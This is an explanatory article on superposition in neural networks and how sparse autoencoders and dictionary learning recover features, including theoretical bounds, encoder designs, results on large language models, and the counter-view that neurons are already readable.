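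If the running example has random feature directions and 12 features are active at strength 1, a readout along another feature's direction picks up a little from each of them. These contributions have mixed signs, so they mostly cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the typical size of this interference as √(k/d), which is about 0.15 here. If the 12 active features are instead the ones that overlap most with that direction, all with the same sign, the interference is about 1.6, which is larger than the signal from an active feature.

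A guarantee for every possible combination has to cover that second case, and one for typical combinations can ignore it. The difference accounts for most of the apparent disagreement between published results. Up to constant factors, the number of dimensions each readout needs is:

| Readout | What it recovers | Every combination | Typical combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Strengths, within a fixed tolerance | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | k log n |
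| Linear map, bias and ReLU | Which on/off features are active | the same range | k log n |
| Sparse optimisation | Exact strengths | k log(n/k) | k log(n/k) |

Garg and colleagues proved the worst-case bounds for a linear map. The typical-case figure comes from Vompa's *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), which assumes random directions. For the ReLU readout, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that suitable dictionaries can handle about d/log n active features in the typical case but only about √d in the worst case. If a dictionary attained the coherence bound in the running example, the exact worst-case limit for this readout would be 12 active features.

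The ReLU does not improve the worst case, even though it was essential in the toy model. A ReLU never reverses the order of its inputs, so if its output separates the cases where a feature is active from those where it isn't, the weighted sum before it already separated them. The ReLU does help on average, by removing small errors on inactive features.

Those small errors also explain a puzzling result from Shi and colleagues. When features are independent and have equal variance, a linear readout can explain at most d/n of their total variance, which is one eighth in the running example. It can still read every feature to within a small tolerance. Sparse features vary so little that slight errors on thousands of inactive ones can add up to a large amount compared with the total variance.

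The constants matter at realistic sizes. Suppose we want all n = 4,096 readouts to be within 0.5 of the truth with 99% reliability when k = 12 features are active. Without noise, Vompa's formula, 2k ln(2n/0.01)/0.5², gives about 1,300 dimensions. The random construction of Garg and colleagues, which covers every combination of active features, guarantees this accuracy with about 24,000. Both are sufficient conditions, so fewer dimensions may be enough. The worst-case guarantee is useless at this size, though, because 4,096 dimensions would already give each feature its own.

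The typical case seems more relevant to a language model, but it assumes that features' directions are unrelated to which features occur together, and this may be false. In the word model of Prieto and colleagues, words that often appeared together had overlapping directions, so their interference would tend to add up. A typical-case guarantee also allows recovery to fail on rare combinations of features. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", where a network can't rely on "Christmas" usually appearing with "December". Vompa calls the connection between this theory and real language models speculative.

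A linear readout can sometimes separate features whose directions overlap, because it doesn't have to point in the same direction as the feature it reads. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap heavily, but the readout (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Garg and colleagues construct cases where all the feature directions nearly coincide and each is almost perpendicular to its own readout. These cases require long vectors, because if all lengths are close to 1, each readout must roughly align with its feature. A feature can therefore have one direction for writing and another for reading, and neither is the "true" one.

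### Learning the directions

So far we have assumed that we know W, but in dictionary learning we see only the activation vectors. We can reorder the features, or double the length of a direction and halve the corresponding strengths, without changing any activation vector. So at best we can identify the dictionary up to order and scale.

Without sparsity, we couldn't recover the features even up to order and scale, because we could mix the strengths with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the dictionary. Sparsity prevents this mixing. Hillar and Sommer show that if such a matrix turns every k-sparse list into another k-sparse list, and k is smaller than the length of the list, then the matrix can only reorder and rescale the entries.

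Recovering the feature directions requires data in which the features occur in varied combinations. If only one feature is ever active at a time, the activation vectors lie on n lines through the origin, and those lines are the feature directions. If two are active at a time, the vectors lie on planes, one for each pair. French texts about cooking lie on one plane, French texts containing HTTP requests lie on another, and the two planes meet in the line for "French". If French texts were always about cooking, we would see only the first plane, and any two lines in it would fit the data equally well. We also need enough samples of each combination to determine its plane.

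Hillar and Sommer prove that if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the data include k + 1 random samples for each possible combination of k features, then with probability one the dictionary and the feature strengths are unique up to order and scale. Any algorithm will recover them if it reconstructs the data exactly using a dictionary of the same size and at most k active entries per sample.

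The theorem's guarantee can require an impractical number of samples. With 4,096 features and two active at a time, it requires about 25 million, which is feasible. With 12 active at a time, it requires about 6 × 10³⁵. Fewer samples may be enough, perhaps far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright proved in 2012 that on the order of n log n random samples are enough for a square dictionary, which has n features and n neurons. Their result covers features that are rotated away from the neuron axes, but not superposition, where features outnumber neurons. Real activations also contain noise, which *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) addresses.

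Uniqueness doesn't tell us how to find the dictionary. The usual method, sparse coding, starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, it finds strengths z for each activation vector that make

‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

small, where λ sets how heavily the method penalises active features. Then, with the strengths fixed, it adjusts the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. The combined problem can have many local solutions, and the method may settle in a poor one.

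*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) sets out the whole argument for recovery. It starts from a theorem that if a classifier reaches the lowest possible training loss, and the data meet certain conditions, its representation is a linear function of the variables that generated the data. Compressed sensing then gives the conditions under which those variables can be recovered, and sparse coding recovers them. The paper illustrates the linearity with an image model, whose activation vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its vectors for pictures of each alone.

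Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the linearity theorem and compressed sensing. The theorem assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as there are variables, so it does not apply to superposition. It also deals with dense variables on a sphere, whereas compressed sensing needs sparse ones. In superposition, linearity is still a hypothesis with some supporting experiments.

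### Why one pass can miss the best code

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation vector, which is slow when there are billions of vectors. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one encoder, a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, and applies it once to each vector. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy, compared with the best sparse code, the amortisation gap.

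The colours show how a gap arises. With the three arrows as readouts and a ReLU, pure red gives (1, −½, −½) before the ReLU and, correctly, (1, 0, 0) after it. Purple gives (½, −1, ½) before the ReLU and (½, 0, ½) after it. The encoder finds the right colours but at half their strength, because red and blue each reduce the other's readout by ½.

We can fix this by repeatedly subtracting what the current answer explains, reading the remainder in the same way, and adding the result to the answer. The strengths of red and blue rise from ½ to ¾ to ⅞ and approach 1, while the ReLU keeps green at zero.

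O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that no choice of encoder weights can remove the amortisation gap. An encoder can be correct whenever a single feature is active, even if that feature pushes the readouts of the others below zero, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. When two features are active together, though, the negative push from one reduces the output for the other. For the encoder to be correct for every pair, all these pushes must be exactly zero. It would then need n independent readouts, one for each feature, but a d-dimensional vector can support only d.

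The theorem is only about recovering exact strengths for every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder can succeed on most codes. It is also compatible with the ReLU results of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, which are about finding which features are active. In the purple example, the encoder finds the active features but gets their strengths wrong. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder's design lets it produce the best code for every activation vector and training gets it to do so.

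O'Neill and colleagues first measured the effect of this gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the features' directions and their strengths, sparse coding's estimates of the strengths correlated with the true values more than 10% better than a sparse autoencoder's did. Sparse coding also recovered the directions about 10% better.

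The results were different on GPT-2, where O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 entries on a 768-dimensional residual stream. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 latents per method, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the explanations to predict when the latents would be active. The median score for these predictions (out of 1) was about 0.6 for both the sparse autoencoder and the iterative method, and 0.83 for an encoder with an extra hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the iterative method's result to an implementation that they had not tuned for this scale. The score measures how easy the latents are to explain, and a latent can be easy to explain without matching a feature of the network.

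Vompa compared one-pass and iterative encoders on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, allowing 32 active latents per input. One iterative encoder corrects all the strengths in each round and keeps the largest, much like the second look at purple. The other, matching pursuit, picks the best-matching direction, subtracts its contribution and repeats. "Added loss" is how much worse the model performed when it ran on the reconstruction.

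| Encoder | CLIP, R² of reconstruction | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Thresholding, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Thresholding, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Every iterative method Vompa tried helped on CLIP. On Qwen, matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half, while 16 rounds of thresholding increased it, even though every encoder reconstructed the Qwen activations with an R² of about 0.999. Vompa attributes this to a few very large strengths that dominate the language model's activations, which matching pursuit removes before it looks for smaller ones. So the best encoder seems to depend on the model, and a one-pass encoder can do much worse than an iterative one.

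### What must hold in a trained network

For the argument to carry over, a trained network and the data from it must meet these conditions, at least approximately:

- **Features add up**, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. Klindt and colleagues note that a plain sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" can't tell a blue triangle and a red square from a red triangle and a blue square, so the network would need further features for such pairings.
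- **Few are active at once.** The number of dimensions must exceed k log(n/k) by some constant factor, and a one-pass readout needs more room still. Nobody knows k or n for a language model.
- **No small group of directions nearly cancels out.** Random directions are safe in this respect. Tight clusters of related features, like those that Prieto and colleagues found, are less so.
- **Features occur in varied combinations.** If two features always appear together in fixed proportion, the activations give no reason to separate them.
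- **The data contain enough examples**, including examples of rare features.
- **The rest of the activation vector is small.** Noise, or structure that isn't sparse, can hide weak features or show up as false ones.
- **The dictionary is about the right size.** The uniqueness theorem compares dictionaries with equally many entries, and we don't know how many a real layer needs.
- **Training finds a good solution.** The theorem applies only if the learned codes are both sparse enough and accurate, and neither a local solution nor a one-pass encoder guarantees that.

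## How sparse autoencoders learn a wide dictionary and what they found

Most researchers accept the amortisation gap in exchange for speed, and train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried several classical methods before settling on SAEs. They chose SAEs partly for speed and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover variables that the network itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at reading overlapping features.

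### From activation vectors to a dictionary

To collect training data for an SAE, a researcher picks one place in the network, runs the network on a large body of text, and saves the activation vector at that place for each token. Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and saved the vectors for 250 tokens from each. They shuffled the vectors so that every training batch mixed many subjects, and trained the SAE on about 8 billion of them.

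The SAE encodes each activation vector h as a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

It then decodes z into a reconstruction h′ of the original vector:

h′ = Dz + b

In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, h has 512 numbers and z has 4,096. Each latent has one row of the encoder E and one column of the decoder D. The row determines which activation patterns switch the latent on. The column is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction, and these columns together form the dictionary. The bias b is roughly a typical activation vector. The encoder subtracts it and the decoder adds it back, so the latents only have to account for how a token's activations differ from b. The bias c gives each latent its own threshold, like the bias in the toy model.

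Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small, averaged over all the vectors:

‖h − h′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

As in sparse coding, λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The penalty needs no absolute values here because the ReLU leaves no negative entries in z. Training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D to match, so Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every column at 1.

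The researcher has to choose λ and the width (the number of latents). A wider SAE can reconstruct better with the same number of latents active, and each latent tends to be more specific, but training takes more compute. Bricken and colleagues calculate that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion weights for a layer of 10,000 neurons. They also looked for a single measure of dictionary quality and did not find a satisfactory one.

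Early SAEs differed in whether each latent used the same direction for encoding and decoding. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one matrix for both because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be close to the one that defines it. Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices and found that when two latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were less similar, which reduced the false signal each latent picked up from the other. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

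### Keeping few latents active

Ideally, the penalty would count the active latents. But a count changes in jumps, so it gives training no slope to follow, and the sum of strengths is a convenient substitute. The trouble is that the sum also penalises strength. Suppose an activation vector is a times the direction of a single latent. The loss is then

(a − z)² + λz

and it is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 3 comes out as 2.8, a true strength of 1 comes out as 0.8, and anything below 0.2 disappears. Removing the weakest latents is the purpose of the penalty, but it also makes every surviving latent too weak, an error known as shrinkage.

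In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) checked trained SAEs for shrinkage. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then recalculated the latents' strengths to get the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with the penalty, the strengths tended to rise.

Newer designs separate the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strengths. A gated SAE uses a separate calculation for each and applies the sparsity penalty only to the one that chooses latents. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced later in 2024, keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, averaging k per token.

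Here is what four of the rules do to the same encoder outputs, for two tokens and four latents:

| Rule | Token A: 3, 1, 0.4, 0.2 | Token B: 2, 1.8, 1.6, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a bias of −0.3 | 2.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 1.7, 1.5, 1.3, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1.8, 1.6, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1.8, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK with k = 2 on average | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1.8, 1.6, 0 |

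TopK drops the 1.6 from token B even though it keeps a weaker 1 for token A. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that forcing every token to use exactly k latents is probably not ideal, and BatchTopK relaxes this requirement. In their comparison, which predates BatchTopK, the gated, JumpReLU and TopK designs all reconstructed activations better than the ReLU design with the same number of active latents, and TopK did best overall. Shrinkage explains only part of the difference between ReLU and TopK, because ReLU still did worse after they recalculated the strengths.

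### Latents that never fire

A latent that is zero on some input has no effect on the reconstruction, so training on that input does not change its weights. A latent that is zero on every input therefore stays at zero and is called dead. Dead latents can make up most of a wide dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents at intervals during training. They picked inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly and reset the dead latents to point toward those inputs, with small encoder weights so that the revived latents would at first fire only weakly. Gao and colleagues started each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions, and added a second loss that trains the dead latents to predict the part of the input that the live ones fail to reconstruct. Only 7% of the latents in their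 largest dictionary were dead, but in the largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), about 65% of almost 34 million latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

### The first results on small models

In a 2022 interim report, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed SAEs as a way to undo superposition. Cunningham and colleagues followed up by training SAEs on the residual streams of two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU.

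They scored latents automatically, much as O'Neill and colleagues later did. GPT-4 explained each latent from five pieces of text, GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on ten other pieces, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In the early layers of the smaller model, latents scored far better than the residual stream's own axes, random directions, or the directions found by principal or independent component analysis. This advantage shrank in deeper layers. In layer 4, latents scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they scored hardly better than the alternatives.

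Scores varied a lot between latents. Among the first five in the layer 1 dictionary, one described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one described as actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11. A more convincing latent fired almost only on apostrophes. Removing its contribution mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s", as in "let's". This latent did not respond to every apostrophe, and other latents covered cases such as "we'll" and "don't".

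Two further results complicate the case for superposition. Dictionaries with fewer latents than residual stream dimensions scored similarly to wide ones on interpretability. The scores therefore show that SAEs find directions that are easy to explain, but not that there are more features than dimensions. And when Cunningham and colleagues varied λ, reconstruction got steadily worse as fewer latents were active, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural number of active latents. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

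Bricken and colleagues published their study a few weeks later. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the 512 neurons of an MLP layer, the kind of layer where Cunningham and colleagues had struggled with dead latents. In the main dictionary of 4,096 latents, 168 were dead and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups from their ratings.

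Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Each range could get up to 14 points for a confident, specific and consistent interpretation. The sample covered weak as well as strong activations, because many mixed neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest activations. The median neuron got 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median range for latents got 12. The sample was small and the only rater had a stake in the result, but the gap is very large.

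### One latent in detail

Bricken and colleagues examined a few latents much more closely, including one that responds to Arabic script. They chose these because a computer can check whether a token belongs to the category, so the examples aren't typical. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The latent also doesn't fire on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different latent.

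The latent's effect on the output matches this interpretation, since its activity raises the probability of Arabic characters and removing it makes the model worse at predicting them. No single neuron does the same thing. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. This seems to be common. In Nanda's replication on a different one-layer model, about 92% of latents had directions spread over more than ten neurons.

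To check that the latents were not an accident of one training run, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and fitted a separate dictionary to it. The Arabic latent had a correlation of 0.91 with its closest match in the second dictionary. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

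They also trained an SAE on a copy of the transformer with randomly shuffled weights, to see how much of what an SAE finds comes from the text alone. Many of its latents fired on one particular token, and the researchers could make little sense of most of the others. But the shuffled network had a higher automated interpretability score than the real one, because a latent that fires on a single token is trivial to explain. A high score on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the network has learned.

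### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The 2023 results did not show whether the method would work on a model that people used. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the network, with about one million, four million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

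Many of the latents responded to fairly abstract concepts. Almost all of the strongest activations of the best-known latent are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones include other bridges and tourist attractions. Another latent responds to transport infrastructure such as tunnels and ferries, and also to wormholes. Some latents respond to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries only on text. These responses across languages and images are hard to explain if the latents just track particular words.

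To test how specific the latents were, Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four latents fitted the proposed interpretation. The strong activations all fitted, but the researchers had picked these four latents because they were easy to interpret. They also found latents related to deception and power-seeking, but cautioned against reading much into this, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

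In June 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Their main interest was in how the error changes with size. For n latents, k of them active, they fitted the formula

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation vector. The first part falls as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on n at all. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for one million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. Even an infinitely wide dictionary would be left with 0.20.

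Gao and colleagues had not expected this floor. They suggest that the activations may contain noise, or some structure that is not a sparse sum of directions. The formula was fitted to dictionaries of finite size, so the exact floor is uncertain, and the formula can't hold for an infinitely wide one. Such a dictionary, they point out, could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent and reveal nothing about the network. So a dictionary can reconstruct activations well from few latents without having found the right features.

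Gao and colleagues also criticized the usual interpretability scores because they can reward explanations that are too broad. One latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well. This problem gets worse in wide dictionaries, whose latents are more specific. When they looked at random activations, a large fraction of those in GPT-4 still did not fit a single clear meaning. They hoped better training and larger dictionaries might fix this.

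Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, where n is the number of latents. Doubling the number of latents therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens, and since each token also takes about twice as much computation to process, the total computation roughly triples. Larger language models also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

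### Dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Dictionaries for commercial models are mostly private, so outside researchers depend on open ones. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a very large collection for Gemma 3, a family of open language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents for every layer, plus dictionaries of about a million latents for the residual stream at four depths. Even the widest are much narrower than the largest ones for Claude and GPT-4, but the collection covers whole networks instead of one layer, and anyone can download it.

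The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 use JumpReLU. A penalty pushes the number of active latents per token towards a target between 10 and 150. Because a count has no slope, training uses an estimated one. A second penalty applies to latents that fire very often, and McDougall and colleagues could use it to eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They also used nested "Matryoshka" training, which pushes the first latents in a dictionary to work as a smaller dictionary. For the chat versions of Gemma, they adapted existing dictionaries using the models' answers to real user prompts, which took less compute than training new ones from scratch.

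Some dictionaries in the collection are transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing their own input, so their latents describe what the layer computes. Other versions span several layers, because a network may spread one feature across them. If every layer can write to every later one, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation by starting from trained single-layer dictionaries and skipping calculations for inactive latents. According to Endigest's automated summary of the announcement, the whole effort stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

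McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no agreed way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They are now more interested in using existing SAEs to trace circuits and debug strange behaviour than in inventing new kinds. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also says that the team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

The method needs only a large set of activation vectors, so it isn't limited to text. Vompa's comparison of encoders included SAEs on the image model CLIP. Other researchers have designed SAEs for large vision models, including Archetypal SAE, which is meant to produce more stable dictionaries.

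### From latents to real features

Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether these results show that networks are made of features, but said their experiments had made them more confident in some version of the superposition hypothesis. Their reasoning has three steps, and each has a weak point.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find many interpretable latents, most of which don't correspond to a neuron. A latent's strength also seems to track how intense or certain a property is. Each latent has small, apparently meaningless effects on unrelated output tokens, as one would expect if features interfere with each other. These findings are consistent with a layer that stores more features than it has neurons. However, researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has, so the number of latents alone can't establish this. Interpretability scores can't establish it either. Shi and colleagues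 cite work from 2026 in which SAEs had to keep their directions close to a random starting point, yet scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Testing whether trained networks pack features together requires evidence that doesn't depend on the width chosen for an SAE.

If separately trained transformers yield similar latents, those latents are unlikely to be accidents of one dictionary. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of it. But their two transformers had the same design and learned from the same text, so the similarity between their latents could partly reflect that text. The conjecture can be tested further, because it predicts that dictionaries should settle on one set of latents as they get wider. This is harder to judge when latents split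 into narrower ones or leave gaps that other latents fill.

Bricken and colleagues' last and best evidence is how latents affect the network's output. SAE training uses only the activations, not what the rest of the network does with them. The Arabic latent nevertheless raises the probability of Arabic characters, and they argue that this effect must come from the network because correlations in the text could not have produced it. The shuffled network supports this argument, since its latents had no sensible effects on the output. This evidence is easiest to obtain in a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is almost linear. In a deep network, many more layers process the activations before the output, so researchers have to intervene on latents and measure what changes to find out whether the network uses them.

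## The view that neurons are already the right units

Training a dictionary is only worthwhile if the neurons are hard to read. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are easy to read and that the field had spent years trying to untangle networks that weren't tangled. In November, colleagues at Goodfire and two researchers at Anthropic followed with measurements on language models. The view applies only to neurons in MLP layers, not to the axes of the residual stream.

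### Rereading the car-and-dog circuit

Olah and colleagues introduced the word "superposition" in 2020 to describe a circuit in InceptionV1. The circuit starts with a neuron that detects cars, which feeds into several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. They published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata, a co-author, never saw another.

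Cammarata now thinks that the circuit contains no hidden features, because no later neuron uses the combination. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the new analysis. With help from automated agents, Cammarata's team traced gradients through the circuit and cut connections one at a time. They found that the "dog" neurons respond to anything that faces the camera and looks symmetrical, including a car seen from the front. The signal then goes to both the car and the dog classifiers. These neurons had looked like dog detectors because InceptionV1's training data contain far more dogs than cars, so feature visualization kept converging on images of dogs.

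The team's new reading of the cat-and-car neuron as a V-shape detector also relies on better tools. They kept feature visualization close to the activations that real images produce, since an unrestricted search adds whiskers and fur that may not be necessary to activate the neuron. They also looked for images that suppress the neuron and found round faces, balls and wheels, whereas fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat excite it.

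If these readings are right, the two best-known examples of superposition in vision are not examples of it. Superposition could still occur elsewhere, although Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. Relying on categories judged by eye is also a risk. "V shape" covers foxes, flames and cars, so it could be what the neuron detects or a label that someone found afterwards for a mixture of features. Checking whether the label predicts the neuron's response to new images would distinguish these possibilities.

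### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

The last layer of InceptionV1 used to be the standard example of a hopeless case, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the neurons look less interpretable than they were. Cammarata rates 99–100% of the last layer's neurons as easily interpretable in a version with the same model size and training data, but with architectural changes like those later networks use to help deep layers learn.

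Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. In the most extreme test reported, the team cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One "curves and rings" neuron detected curves at angles that had previously been split among ten neurons, and two others detected circles.

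The squeezed layer is weaker evidence against superposition than it first appears. A simple reading of superposition predicts that ten neurons with that much to represent would mix unrelated features. But in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features share directions only when they are sparse, and curve features probably aren't sparse enough, since most photographs contain curves. The toy model also merged correlated features when space was limited, which is roughly what a "curves and rings" neuron does. The last layer is a better test because its categories are more specific and each appears in few images.

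An even older image classifier, AlexNet, provides contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares explanations based on AlexNet's neurons with ones based on principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations captured less of what the network does and were harder to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet's architecture is also outdated. Either way, how readable neurons are seems to depend a lot on the network.

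### How one neuron comes to respond to several things

Some neurons in modern networks still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its response during training from one thing to a related thing, and then from that to another. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

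高 describes a longer chain in an image model. A neuron that responds to rapeseed flowers also responds to other yellow things, then to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

Cammarata describes superposition as grouping features because they don't interfere with each other, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings tells us almost nothing about the rest. In recursive generalization, each new meaning is closely related to an old one. If neurons develop this way, a researcher can study a confusing neuron by following it back through training. Cammarata did this with the neurons that were hardest to interpret in the original InceptionV1 design and found that they had expanded to reasonable, related meanings.

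The two explanations are harder to tell apart when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues found that a toy network gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions because the words occur together, so superposition can group related things too. Almost any two things can also be related through a long enough chain of links, so rapeseed and broccoli would be poor evidence on their own. The chain explanation is testable because each link should appear in training before the next one.

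### Two poles for each neuron

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata found that about 90% of neuron "poles" had a single main function, though many of these also had closely related minor uses. Around 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were still unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

A neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. Neurons in Qwen and most other current language models take two weighted sums of their input, a gate and an "up" value. The gate passes through a smooth version of the ReLU, and the result is multiplied by the up value. If the gate is 3 and the up value is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If the gate is −4 and the up value is the same, the activation is about 0.14, because the function maps −4 to nearly zero. The gate mostly determines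 whether the neuron fires, and the up value determines the sign when it does. A neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when negative, so the two poles push the model in opposite directions.

A neuron's two poles can belong to a single variable if they are opposites, like V shapes and round shapes. If they represent unrelated features, the neuron stores two features in one dimension, as in the toy model's opposed pair. So even if an audit found that every pole represented only one feature, there could still be up to twice as many features as neurons.

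The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation the auditor still counts. One neuron's strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones include stories of other voyages and steam engines, so loosening the cut-off raises its count from one job to several related ones. Cammarata acknowledges this and trusts each neuron's natural range more than any standard threshold. Some of the apparent extra jobs were artifacts of the tool. The *Titanic* neuron often fires when "boat" is about to appear, and the tool didn't detect this because it used only earlier text.

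Cammarata examined small samples of neurons more closely and found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations. The 2023 human ratings, in which the median neuron scored zero, also covered weak activations, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing. Cammarata cautions against relying too heavily on the percentages and is more interested in why things share a neuron.

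### Testing a neuron's description

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in more detail. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A shared expert also processes every token.

They first tested how many neurons matter on a given token by keeping only the strongest activations among the chosen experts in each layer and setting the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, which somewhat supports judging neurons by their strong activations.

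Next, they grouped each neuron's roles by what the neuron does in the network, leaving the similarity of the texts that activate it as a secondary question:

1. For a strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. This gave a small circuit around the neuron.
2. They repeated this for many activations and clustered the circuits.
3. They treated each cluster as a "mode", meaning one computational role.

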